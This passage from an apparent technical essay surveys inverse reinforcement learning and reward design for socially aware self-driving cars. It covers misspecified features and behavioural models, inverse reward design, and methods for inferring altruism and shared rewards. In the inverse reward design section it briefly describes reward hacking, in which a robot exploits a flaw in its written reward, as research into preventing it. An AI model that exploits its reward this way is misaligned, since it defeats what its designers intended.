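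A company can produce a selfish car without the decomposition, by training on aggressive drivers or writing a selfish reward. The decomposition makes this easier, since the company only has to change one number and retrain. It also leaves a record of the decision, but the record helps only if regulators have the right to see it.

A single number can't represent all the people affected. Koev's α sets the balance between the car and other vehicles, but it doesn't determine how to weigh a cyclist's safety against a driver's delay. Norms also differ between places. Koev cites a comparison of driving in six countries and notes that a gap that seems normal on a shared city street may seem dangerously small on a motorway. Knox and colleagues conclude that an ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the region and the people affected as inputs.

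Meeting these objections would add to the designer's work. With separate weights for cars, cyclists, pedestrians and passengers on three types of road, the designer would have to justify twelve numbers instead of one. People could debate each number publicly, but they would find the whole set harder to judge.

### The work of collecting and checking demonstrations

Learning more of the reward from data would require fewer formulas, but Abouelazm and colleagues note that IRL needs a lot of computation and a diverse data set to generalise well. Recordings from demonstrators of varying quality cause additional problems. Some methods can learn from them if someone ranks the recordings or labels how good they are, but Koev points out that driving data sets rarely include this information. The data sets also don't record drivers' social intentions, so Koev used simulated experts. Training each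 expert took the equivalent of about 58 days of simulated driving.

The decomposition reduces this burden when a designer wants to change α. Koev stores the individual and social rewards separately for every recorded step, along with their returns, so the designer can recompute the target and retrain without collecting new recordings or asking anyone to label the drivers.

But computing the two rewards is a form of labelling. In a simulator, a program can read the position and speed of every car. For recordings from a real road, the designer would need the same information about all neighbours within 20 metres, a map of the lanes, and a way to tell whether a neighbour braked because of the car or for another reason. Errors in any of these would end up in the target. People would have to watch a sample of the recordings and compare their judgements with the computed rewards to find them.

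If people have to watch recordings anyway, they could instead pick one behavioural group to train on. Watching twenty 20-second clips from each of three groups would take 20 minutes, which is surely less time than setting and testing seventeen numbers. Someone would have to repeat this for every new data set, and the approach fails if no group drives as the designer wants. The designer should also write down the reasons for the choice, since an auditor would have no formula to inspect.

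## What happens when the hand-specified part is wrong?

Designers will get some of this work wrong, and they can make three kinds of mistake:

- A missing feature. The demonstrators care about something that the designer left out.
- A wrong known term. The designer fixes the formula for one part of the reward, and it doesn't match what the demonstrators want.
- A wrong behavioural model. The designer misunderstands how the demonstrators' reward leads to their actions, for example by assuming that drivers see every car around them.

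In all three cases, the algorithm may still find a reward that predicts the recordings well.

### A missing feature

Suppose drivers at a junction choose once between going and waiting. At an empty junction, going is worth 2 more to them than waiting. This difference falls by 1 if another car wants to cross and by 3 if a pedestrian does. The designer includes a feature for the car but none for the pedestrian. All the recordings come from a shopping street where cars and pedestrians appear at the same hours, so every recording has both or neither.

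The algorithm gives the car a weight of −4, which covers both effects and fits the recordings perfectly. The table shows what happens when cars and pedestrians appear separately, with probabilities from the maximum-entropy model.

| Who wants to cross | In the recordings? | Drivers' net reward for going | Drivers who go | Learned net reward | Predicted share who go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
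| Car and pedestrian | Yes | −2 | 12% | −2 | 12% |
| Car only | No | 1 | 73% | −2 | 12% |
| Pedestrian only | No | −1 | 27% | 2 | 88% |

A self-driving car that always takes the higher-valued action would stop for a lone car, which most drivers wouldn't do, and fail to stop for a lone pedestrian. If a few recordings contained a lone pedestrian, the fit would be slightly worse, but a designer who checks only average accuracy might not notice.

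### A wrong known term

Now suppose drivers lose 0.25 for each second they wait and gain 2 from letting another car through. At the recorded junction, letting a car through takes four seconds. The net reward for going rather than waiting is 4 × 0.25 − 2 = −1, so 27 per cent of drivers go.

The designer mistakenly fixes the cost of delay at 1 per second and lets the algorithm learn the value of letting someone through. The algorithm has to set this value to 5 to match the recordings, because 4 − 5 is also −1. A reader would conclude that drivers are two and a half times as considerate as they are. Yet at a junction where letting a car through takes six seconds, the learned reward predicts that 73 per cent of drivers will go, when only 38 per cent would.

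Recordings with different delays would expose this mistake, since no single value fits them all. But if the learned part can also depend on the delay, it will subtract 0.75 per second, which cancels the designer's mistake and makes the total reward correct. The mistake then reappears only if the designer changes one part without the other. For instance, if the designer later corrects the cost of delay to 0.25 without refitting the rest, the net reward for going becomes −2 minus 0.5 per second. The car would then always wait, and its preference for waiting would grow with the delay.

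A wrong anchor, as described earlier, is even harder to find, because no recordings of the same behaviour can reveal it.

### Good predictions and wrong values

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans argue that a wrong behavioural model can predict people's actions well and still get their values wrong. They say a designer can misjudge which actions were possible for a person, what the person knew and what they were planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes full knowledge will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. By the same reasoning, it will infer that a driver who pulls out without noticing a cyclist does not care about cyclists.

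The main worked example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work carries a penalty of 1, and finishing earns her a reward R, minus a little for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice leaves it until the last day.

Steinhardt and Evans compared how two models update their estimates of R from Alice's behavior. One model assumes that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that she doesn't care enough about the paper to do the work. When she finishes on the last day, its estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the model now treats everything she did as noise. The other model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate effort and so keep putting work off.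 It never assigns a high probability to R being below 1.

Long-term plans make the problem worse. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors in how it represents the plan might bring it below 99 per cent. An algorithm that chooses the more accurate model would then infer the wrong values.

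Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal should predict better, because the details of real behaviour can reveal that goal. The way a person studies, for example, may reveal preparation for an exam. They reply that such a model doesn't always predict better, and point out that, at the time, simple language models that ignored grammar predicted the next word better than models built around it.

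These examples are hypothetical or simulated, but there is also experimental evidence. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested IRL with many models of human behaviour from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. More accurate models led to smaller errors, so improving a model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

### Which behavioural models are close enough?

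Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which mistakes in the behavioural model do no harm. Let f be the algorithm's model, which turns a reward into a policy, and g the way the demonstrator really behaves. With unlimited data, the algorithm finds a reward that satisfies

f(learned reward) = g(true reward).

The mistake is harmless if every learned reward that satisfies this equation is equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate use a weaker standard of equivalence, under which the two rewards have the same optimal policies, and a stricter one, under which the rewards rank all policies in the same order. For the mistake to count as harmless, they also require that f could have produced the observed policy and that f would lead to an equivalent reward if f were correct.

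They apply these standards to three models. The Boltzmann model resembles the maximum-entropy model, but it computes action values as if the demonstrator will act optimally after the current step. The table lists the demonstrators for which each model still leads to an equivalent reward.

| Algorithm's model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Every action has some chance, and the most probable actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with a different level of randomness |
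| Maximum entropy | The demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies as the true one | The demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model with a different level of randomness |
| Perfectly optimal | No mistake is harmless | No mistake is harmless |

A correct ranking requires the level of randomness to be the same in every state, so a driver who is more careless at quiet junctions than at busy ones violates the conditions. If the designer needs only the optimal policy, the Boltzmann model works under much weaker conditions. The driver can be careless in any pattern as long as the best action is always the most likely.

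None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions, even under the weaker standard. The result for the discount factor requires only at least one state where the choice of action affects where the agent goes next. In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would probably still give similar optimal policies and a similar ranking.

### Small mistakes with large effects

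Skalse and Abate (2024) later showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that there is no such guarantee. They use the distance from 0 to 1 mentioned earlier, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, a mistaken model keeps the error within ε if and only if the demonstrator always behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of the true one.

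The table gives their results for particular mistakes.

| Mistake | Possible error in the reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong level of randomness | 0 | The Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model is otherwise correct |
| Slightly wrong policy | Arbitrarily close to 1 | Small changes in the reward cause small changes in the model's policy, and the candidates include every reward of some fixed overall size |
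| Slightly wrong discount factor | No guarantee below 0.5 | Shaping doesn't affect the model's policy, actions affect where the agent goes, and the designer allows all rewards |
| Slightly wrong transitions | No guarantee below 0.5 | Redistribution between an action's possible outcomes doesn't affect the model's policy, and the designer allows all rewards |

A small error in the policy can matter when a driver is nearly indifferent. If going is worth 0.01 more than waiting, the driver goes 50.25 per cent of the time; if it is worth 0.01 less, the driver goes 49.75 per cent of the time. No realistic number of recordings could reliably distinguish the two cases, but their rewards rank going and waiting in opposite orders. Allowing only large rewards doesn't solve this, because a shaping term can make a reward large without affecting behaviour.

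Shaping also explains the sensitivity to the discount factor. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.90 and the algorithm uses 0.89. A shaping term that cancels out under the demonstrator's discount factor leaves a remainder of 0.01 · Φ(s′) at every step under the algorithm's. If the potentials are in the thousands, this remainder is tens of points per step.

These are worst cases, and the results for discounting and transitions assume that any reward is possible. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidate rewards could remove the pairs that cause the problem. In an example from their 2022 paper, the designer knows that only one transition earns a reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. A hand-specified component can therefore protect against mistakes in the behavioural model, but only if the true reward is still among the candidates.

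### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most behavioural models also assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who improve as they go, such as someone still finding out which films they like.

One of their models assumes only that the person's average loss per step, compared with the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn to choose well by copying the person's most recent choice. If the choices don't change the situation and the person's total loss over T steps is at most f(T), the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). But no algorithm can guarantee that its estimate of the reward becomes accurate, because people with different rewards can behave identically.

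In the other model, the person chooses according to the Boltzmann model, using estimates that converge to the true values. As with the earlier comparisons, the person's mistakes then help reveal the reward, and the observer can recover it once its overall level is fixed. This stronger guarantee depends on a more specific assumption about how people learn.

### Wrong assumptions about teammates

When demonstrators respond to each other, the designer also has to model what each expects from the others. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) does this with a short list of hand-written rewards, called profiles. The algorithm uses each agent's actions to estimate how probable each profile is for that agent, and updates the estimate at every step. It then learns the reward of that agent's teammate with maximum-entropy IRL, using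 those probabilities to simulate the agent.

They tested the method on a simulated rescue by a medic and an explorer, who must both be present to evacuate a victim. The data consisted of 16 runs of 25 steps each. The table shows the summed differences in feature totals between the demonstrations and the behaviour under the learned rewards. Chance alone produces differences of 2.38 for the medic and 2.25 for the explorer when the simulation is repeated with the true rewards.

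| Profiles for the teammate | Difference, medic | Difference, explorer | Explorer's learned weight on answering calls for help (true value 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 4.52 | 3.06 | 0.01 |
| Opposite of the true reward only | Did not converge | Did not converge | None |
| True, opposite and random | 7.53 | 2.13 | 0.62 |
| Random, task only and social only | 4.50 | 1.26 | 0.26 |

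Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of profiles is "paramount". The evidence for this comes mainly from the second row, where the algorithm had to treat a cooperative teammate as someone with the opposite goals. When the opposite profile was one of three, the algorithm gave it a very low probability by the end of a run and still converged. The last row doesn't include the true reward, yet the behaviour in that row was at least as close to the demonstrations as in the other rows. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

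The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to know how considerate a demonstrator is. The explorer's inferred weight on helping varied from 0.01 to 0.62 depending on the profiles, and it was furthest below the true value when the algorithm had a perfect model of the medic. A designer could easily notice the failure to converge, but could not detect this error without knowing the true weight.

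### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can also plan for their own mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it. The designer wrote the reward with certain environments in mind, so it is informative only about situations that occur in them.

The method makes the assumption that Ratner and colleagues later reused, that designers tend to choose weights that work well in the environment in front of them. Let φ̃ be the feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces there. The probability that the true weights are w is then

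P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) means that w becomes more probable only if the written reward suits w better than the alternatives do.

In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets about lava. The training map has no lava, so the lava total is zero whichever reward the designer writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and its probability stays the same as in the prior. If the training map had contained lava on the shortest route, a written weight of zero would have sent the robot across it, and that would have been evidence that the designer doesn't mind lava.

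The robot then chooses the route that does best under the worst plausible weights. Suppose each step costs 0.1 and a shortcut across one lava cell saves six steps. Under the written reward, the shortcut is better by 0.6. If the weight on lava could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the shortcut is worse by 0.4 in the worst case, so the robot goes around the lava.

### Results and costs of inverse reward design

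Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Lava appeared only in the test maps, where it covered 5 per cent of each. When each type of terrain had its own feature, a robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava, whereas one that literally followed the written reward often drove through it.

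Another experiment tested a kind of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. Two sensors gave the same readings for every cell in training but different readings for lava in the test. The written reward relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have produced the same behaviour in training. The cautious robot therefore went to a target for which both sensors gave the same reading. The problem is the same as with the cars and pedestrians that always appeared together.

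In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava and saw only 50 numbers for each cell. It still avoided lava when the designer fitted the written reward directly to these numbers. All the methods did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

This protection has several costs:

- The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold.
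- The designer has to choose a reference point for the worst case. Adding a constant to every feature doesn't affect ordinary planning, but it can change which route looks safest. The average feature totals from training worked best in these tests, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best choice to vary.
- Calculating Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. A faster approximation treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them.
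- The candidates must include something close to the true reward. A linear reward based on the red, green and blue values of each cell, for example, probably couldn't express the right preferences about terrain.

The method also assumes that designers make independent random errors, but a designer who always forgets pedestrians makes a systematic error. Inverse reward design could treat the pedestrian term missing from Koev's social reward as unknown instead of zero, but only if someone first added pedestrians to the list of features. A car that plans for the worst case might then refuse to pass anyone standing near a kerb.

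Ratner and colleagues later made the written reward more informative with a method in which each additional environment can determine weights that the others leave uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggested that the robot could ask the designer about any remaining uncertainty, which would reduce the need for caution.

### Finding out what demonstrators overlooked

Recent studies use this idea of asking when robots learn from demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that people failed to demonstrate properly. If someone always keeps a cup upright but carries it past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not have been paying attention to the laptop.

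The method first uses a language model to remove features that seem irrelevant to the task. It then measures how much each remaining feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with the variation produced by simulated robots that either pursue the feature or ignore it. Finally, the robot reports which features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

Questions are needed because the demonstrations alone can't show why behaviour varies. In the model, a feature's influence on behaviour is how much the person cares about it multiplied by how much they attend to it. If either factor is close to zero, the feature has little influence, and the demonstrations look the same whichever factor is responsible.

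Merker and colleagues had 12 people give a real robot arm extra demonstrations after the robot named the feature, after it showed them its current behaviour, or with no guidance. As a share of the range across test trajectories, true reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed its behaviour and by 0.018 with no guidance. The difference was statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature, so the result supports the explanations but not the detection method, which they tested only in simulation.

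A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two robot movements. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the comparisons it expects to learn most from. In simulation, this beat a standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, explaining which features to focus on helped further.

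Both methods require a list of candidate features, so neither can generate questions about a feature that nobody listed. The language model's judgement of relevance could also be wrong.

People who judge behaviour can overlook things too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of someone who evaluates code and misses a security vulnerability. More than one reward then fits the person's feedback. An algorithm can sometimes still infer the right reward, but only if it has a correct model of what the person believed they were looking at.

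### What a designer can test

The simplest test is to hold back some recordings and see how well the learned reward predicts them. If the designer holds back a random sample from the shopping street, cars and pedestrians will again appear together, and the wrong reward will still predict the recordings well. The designer should instead hold back whole locations or times of day, and look for cases in which quantities that usually occur together occur separately. If no such recordings exist, the designer can create these situations in a simulator and watch what the car does.

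Designers can also refit the reward with a different discount factor, penalty for delay or behavioural model. If the fit hardly changes but the car drives differently at the new junction, the recordings alone don't determine how it drives there. Designers then have to justify the assumption another way, such as by asking drivers about it or recording them under different conditions. Skalse and Abate similarly recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining IRL with other sources of data.

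No test on the original recordings, however many there are, can show whether drivers ignored something because they didn't care about it or because they didn't notice it. It also can't separate the effects of two features that always varied together, such as the cars and pedestrians on the shopping street.

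## Can the components be learned from data instead?

Many of the mistakes described in the last section begin with a hand-written formula. Researchers can instead learn such formulas by comparing agents who want different things, asking people questions, or having a language model write the reward as code. These methods can replace much of the formula-writing, but the designer still has to decide what the algorithm should look for and must also supply data that Koev's method doesn't need.

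### Separating what agents share from what they don't

A group of drivers may prefer different lanes but all want to avoid crashing. Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, present a method called GRID that tries to separate the two. It writes the reward of agent p as

R_p(s,a) = R_shared(s,a) + R_personal(s,a,ω_p),

where ω_p is a short list of numbers that describes the agent. Neural networks learn both parts and the list by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

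1. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the predicted reward and the agent's actual reward.
2. The emphasis loss is −exp(R_shared) / [exp(R_shared) + exp(R_personal)]. Its purpose is to make the shared part account for most of the reward.
3. The embedding loss measures how badly a further network recovers ω_p from the state, the action and the predicted reward. It makes ω_p carry information about what sets the agent apart.

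As with the shared constraints discussed earlier, matching each agent's total reward doesn't determine how to split it into shared and personal parts. In the simplest test, three agents have the rewards cos x + x, cos x and cos x − x, and the intended shared part is cos x. But a shared part of zero would fit equally well, as would a shared part of cos x + x with personal parts of 0, −x and −2x.

Chang and colleagues exclude the unwanted splits mainly by making the personal network tiny, with 4 units per layer against 1,024 in the shared one. When they enlarged the personal network to match and removed the emphasis loss, the shared part became zero everywhere. When they restored the emphasis loss but kept the personal network large, the shared part learned some of the cosine and the personal part learned the rest. They ran this check only on the cosine task, not on driving. The check shows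 that the split depends on assuming personal preferences are simpler than shared ones. If the agents had shared a simple term and differed in complicated ones, the small network might not have been able to represent the differences.

The emphasis loss also depends on the sign of the reward. Suppose every agent receives −1 for a crash. The loss is −0.27 if the shared part contains this penalty and −0.73 if the personal part does. Training minimises the loss, so the emphasis loss alone would put this shared penalty in the personal part. In the experiments, crash penalties ended up in the shared part, which suggests that the personal network's small size is mostly responsible for the correct placement.

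The driving test used Highway-Env, the simulator that Koev used, with three agents on a four-lane road. All three were rewarded for driving fast and not crashing, and each preferred a different lane among the first three. Chang and colleagues trained a new car on only the shared part of the reward. They compared it with a car that copied recorded actions and with AIRL, the adversarial IRL method of Fu and colleagues. The table counts only the true shared reward. The return per step is calculated from the two columns before it.

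| Method | Return | Episode length (steps) | Return per step | Evenness of lane use (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 34.7 | 37.9 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| Copying recorded actions | 29.8 | 31.7 | 0.94 | 1.93 |
| AIRL | 28.8 | 30.4 | 0.95 | 1.89 |

GRID's higher return comes entirely from surviving longer, since it earned slightly less per step than the other two. It even outlasted the demonstrators, who averaged 33.0 steps. Chang and colleagues attribute the longer survival to removing the noise of conflicting lane preferences. Another possible cause is a rescaling they added by hand, which makes the shared reward run from −1 to 1. They rescale because training leaves an arbitrary constant in the shared reward, and where a crash ends the episode, a positive constant rewards staying alive while a negative one rewards crashing early. If the rescaling gives ordinary driving a positive value,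 it adds a bonus for survival.

The comparison is uneven because GRID needs each agent's reward as an input, while the other two methods used only behaviour. In a simulator, the designer can look up these rewards. On a real road, the designer would first have to infer them with IRL, and each inferred reward could contain its own shaping term, which GRID would then divide along with the rest of the reward. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that GRID would depend on the quality of the inferred rewards, and they leave it to future work to learn both parts directly from behaviour.

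They also tested the trained cars as starting points for learning to prefer the fourth lane, which no demonstrator had favoured. GRID's car spent 35 per cent of the maximum episode length there, against 27 per cent for the copying car and 19 per cent for AIRL's. However, a car that had first learned to prefer the wrong lane spent 30 per cent there, and its return of 34.0 was only slightly below GRID's 34.9.

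GRID makes a different distinction from the one the designer needs for Koev's problem. The egoistic expert's reward has no social part and the altruistic expert's has no individual part, so the three experts' rewards have no part in common. In other data, the shared part could reward bad habits, such as following too closely if every recorded driver does so.

### Separating self-interest from concern for others

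Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to Koev's distinction. They assume that

total reward of agent i = rᵢ + aᵢ · (average r of the other agents).

Here rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward, what it wants for itself, and aᵢ is its altruism level. A selfish agent has a level of 0. An agent at 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, and an agent with a negative level wants the others to do badly. With only one other agent, this is the same weighted sum as Koev's, with a equal to tan α, so a level of 1 corresponds to 45°. The social part is the others' welfare, which Koev rejected as a social signal, but here nobody has to write a formula for it because the algorithm learns what the others want.

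Observing a single group doesn't determine the intrinsic rewards, even if the altruism levels are known. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that potential shaping remains possible, as with a single agent. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so the transitions in the shaping term depend on their behaviour.

This also suggests solving the problem by recording the agent with a second group of partners. New partners change the transitions the agent faces, just as a second environment would. For each group, let P_k be the agent's transition table for action k, given how its partners behave. The designer stacks the tables I − γP_k for all actions and places the two groups' stacks side by side. With N states, the resulting matrix must have rank 2N − 1, one less than the maximum. This is Rolland and colleagues' condition for two environments, applied to two groups of partners.

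If this holds for every agent, the recordings determine all the altruism levels exactly and all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. In a two-player game, three agents are enough to show each agent with two partners, if every pair plays.

Hidden altruism levels add no further ambiguity. Suppose Ann always waits for Ben at the junction. She may care about Ben or simply like waiting there, and either motive can lead to the same behaviour when Ben is the only other person involved. But if Cas, who is never in a hurry, takes Ben's place, Ann has less reason to wait if she cares about others, and just as much reason as before if she likes waiting.

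The result depends on several assumptions about the agents:

- They know what the others want. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who know each other, but drivers at a junction are usually strangers.
- Their altruism doesn't depend on whom they meet. A driver who yields to buses but not to sports cars would violate this.
- They have settled into an equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only their own policy, allowing for some randomness.

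The rank condition is also hard to check in practice, as Villin and Dimitrakakis concede, and a designer can't usually choose who meets whom. They therefore recommend using whatever groups are available and estimating the rewards with Bayesian methods. Their simpler method computes the equilibrium for each candidate reward and asks how probable the recorded actions are. Their main method, PORP, first samples policies that fit the recordings and then judges rewards by

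P(reward | policies) ∝ P(reward) · exp(−c · gap).

The gap measures how far the agents' policies are from sensible responses to one another under that reward. The designer sets c according to how close to optimal the agents are likely to be, and also sets priors for the rewards, altruism levels and policies.

### Tests with random games and a kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis first tested the methods on random games with three players and 512 states. The players came from a pool of four agents, so there were four possible groups. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split among the four. The table shows the error in each method's estimate of the altruism level, scaled so that a random guess has an expected error of 1. MAMQL and MAAIRL are earlier methods for several agents.

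| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Simpler Bayesian method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | Not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | Not tested | 3.313 |

Extra groups greatly improved PORP's results and also cut its error in the intrinsic rewards by 86 per cent. The simpler method did nearly as well with one group as with four, although in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. Its priors probably picked out a nearly correct reward from those that fit, and its model of behaviour was correct because all the demonstrators followed the type of equilibrium it assumes. The simpler method was less reliable in four-player games. The results don't show how well PORP would work with people who don't play an equilibrium.

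The second test is more relevant to a designer who wants to choose a car's social angle. Three simulated chefs work in pairs in a kitchen with 3,420 states. One gets a reward for delivering food, one for cooking it, and one for both. Their altruism levels lie between −0.25 and 0, so they are selfish or slightly hostile. Each method uses 1,000 recordings to learn what the chefs want. The designer then replaces one chef with an AI partner, sets its altruism to any level from −8 to 8, and compares it with a partner that knows the true rewards.

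| Method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in how well the remaining chef does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PORP, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying recorded actions | None | None | 0.548 |

With three pairs, PORP produced helpful partners even though no recorded chef was helpful. Koev wants the same result from α, and here the designer set the level of altruism without writing either component. But an agent that has misunderstood what its partner wants can do harm by trying harder to help. As the MAMQL agent's intended altruism rose, the chef working with it did no better, and in some cases did worse.

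Villin and Dimitrakakis's method would be much harder to apply to traffic than to a kitchen. They tested it only in worlds small enough to handle without neural networks, and it requires known transitions. Drivers meet many different people during a trip, so recordings with varied partners are possible in principle. But the recordings would have to follow each driver through several encounters, and a camera at one junction typically records each driver once.

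### Leaders and followers among mice

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, without known transitions or a simulator, which suits animal experiments. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the agents share the features but not the weights. For every action, the method estimates the discounted total of each feature that will follow it, averaged over what the other agents tend to do. It trains with two losses, one that makes recorded actions score higher than alternatives and one that keeps the estimated totals consistent from one step to the next.

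In a simulated game where two players collect gems separately or together, the learned policies earned an average return of 2.95. The demonstrators earned 3.58, MAMQL earned 2.59 and an adversarial method earned 0.52. With continuous actions, the correlation between learned and true rewards ranged from 0.83 in a cooperative task to 0.34 for one role in a competitive task.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The reward function the method learned for the leader depended mostly on the leader's own position, while the follower's rose strongly when the two mice were close together. At short distances, the difference between leaders and followers was statistically significant (P = 0.026), though five pairs is a small sample.

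The designer's influence is clear here. An animal's reward could depend on almost anything, so Zhang and colleagues allowed it to depend only on the two positions and the distance between them. Because the reward contains no term for information, a follower that uses the leader to find the right zone would appear to enjoy the leader's company. Zhang and colleagues say they are looking for rewards compatible with the behaviour, not the unique true ones.

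### Learning where one car affects another

The mouse rewards include something like a learned version of Koev's influence zone, since the data determined how the follower's reward fades with distance. But these rewards describe how much a mouse values being near its partner, whereas the influence zone is supposed to show where one car affects another's behavior.

Koev suggests replacing the hand-drawn zone with one learned from counterfactual interactions, or with a measure of causal responsibility. A designer could try the first by running the same traffic twice in a simulator, once with the car and once without it. The zone would be wherever the neighbours' movements differ by more than some threshold.

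This would correct a fault in Koev's disruption term, which attributes neighbours' slowing to the car even when they slow down for a queue ahead. They would slow down in both runs, so the difference would be zero. It would also adapt to a new road layout without anyone measuring lanes.

It would still leave several decisions to the designer:

- How simulated drivers react. In a simulator that only replays recordings, like the one that Lu and colleagues used, neighbours never respond, so the car would appear to affect nobody.
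- How large a difference has to be to count, and how long afterwards it can occur.
- What to compare the car with, since a comparison with an empty junction gives no credit for waiting.

A measure of responsibility also has to divide blame when several cars contribute to a delay. If two cars enter the junction and a third brakes, removing only one of the first two might make no difference, although together they caused the delay. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, a 2026 paper by Remy, Chang and Leung that Chang and colleagues cite, is about learning how to allocate responsibility.

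### Features that people teach

The methods so far learn from behaviour, but a designer can also ask people directly what matters, which helps when behaviour can't show it. Some recent methods still leave the choice of features to the designer. For instance, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) learns a reward for language models from demonstrations, using a small set of features of each response.

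Bobu and colleagues showed in *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features* (2022) that people can teach a robot the features themselves. The method in *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) lets people teach a robot how a feature's importance depends on the situation. For example, a robot arm should keep away from a hot stove but can pass over a cold one. The person wants safety in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more when it is hot.

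The method starts with a base feature, such as distance to the stove, and learns a "calibrated" version that also takes the rest of the state into account. A person compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects that feature, or that there is no difference. If the stove is cold in both, the person says there is no difference, and the algorithm learns to ignore the distance when the stove is cold. The person then compares situations overall, which determines how the calibrated features trade off against each other.

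In simulation, this method needed a tenth as many overall comparisons as methods that learn from several tasks at once. With five to ten overall comparisons, its rewards were up to 15 per cent more accurate. These figures exclude the questions about individual features, which numbered 100 when one feature depended on context and 300 when three did. The other methods received the same number of questions at this stage, but more general ones. When only one feature depended on context, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues assumed that the user knew which one and asked all 100 questions about it. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context.

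They also measured how much work this takes for people. Twelve participants answered 50 practice questions and then 100 questions for each of two features, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. After only 25 answers, participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the base features. The ratings improved at 50 answers and then levelled off. Fifty answers per feature may therefore be enough in simple cases, and a person could give them in well under an hour.

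This method could fix one of the problems with Koev's yielding term, which rewards a car for stopping even when it has right of way. Instead of writing a rule for priority, the designer could show people pairs of junctions and ask where the car yields more appropriately. But the method requires base features that people can understand, so someone still has to define yielding. It can also miss situations that the random questions rarely cover. In simulation, it sometimes failed to learn that the stove doesn't matter when it is off.

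The participants' answers also differed. For the distance between a sharp utensil and a person, six of the twelve shared one general preference and the other six described five variations on it. A robot in someone's own kitchen can simply follow the owner's answers, but how a car drives affects people who never answered any questions, so the designer would have to decide whose answers count.

### Rewards written by language models

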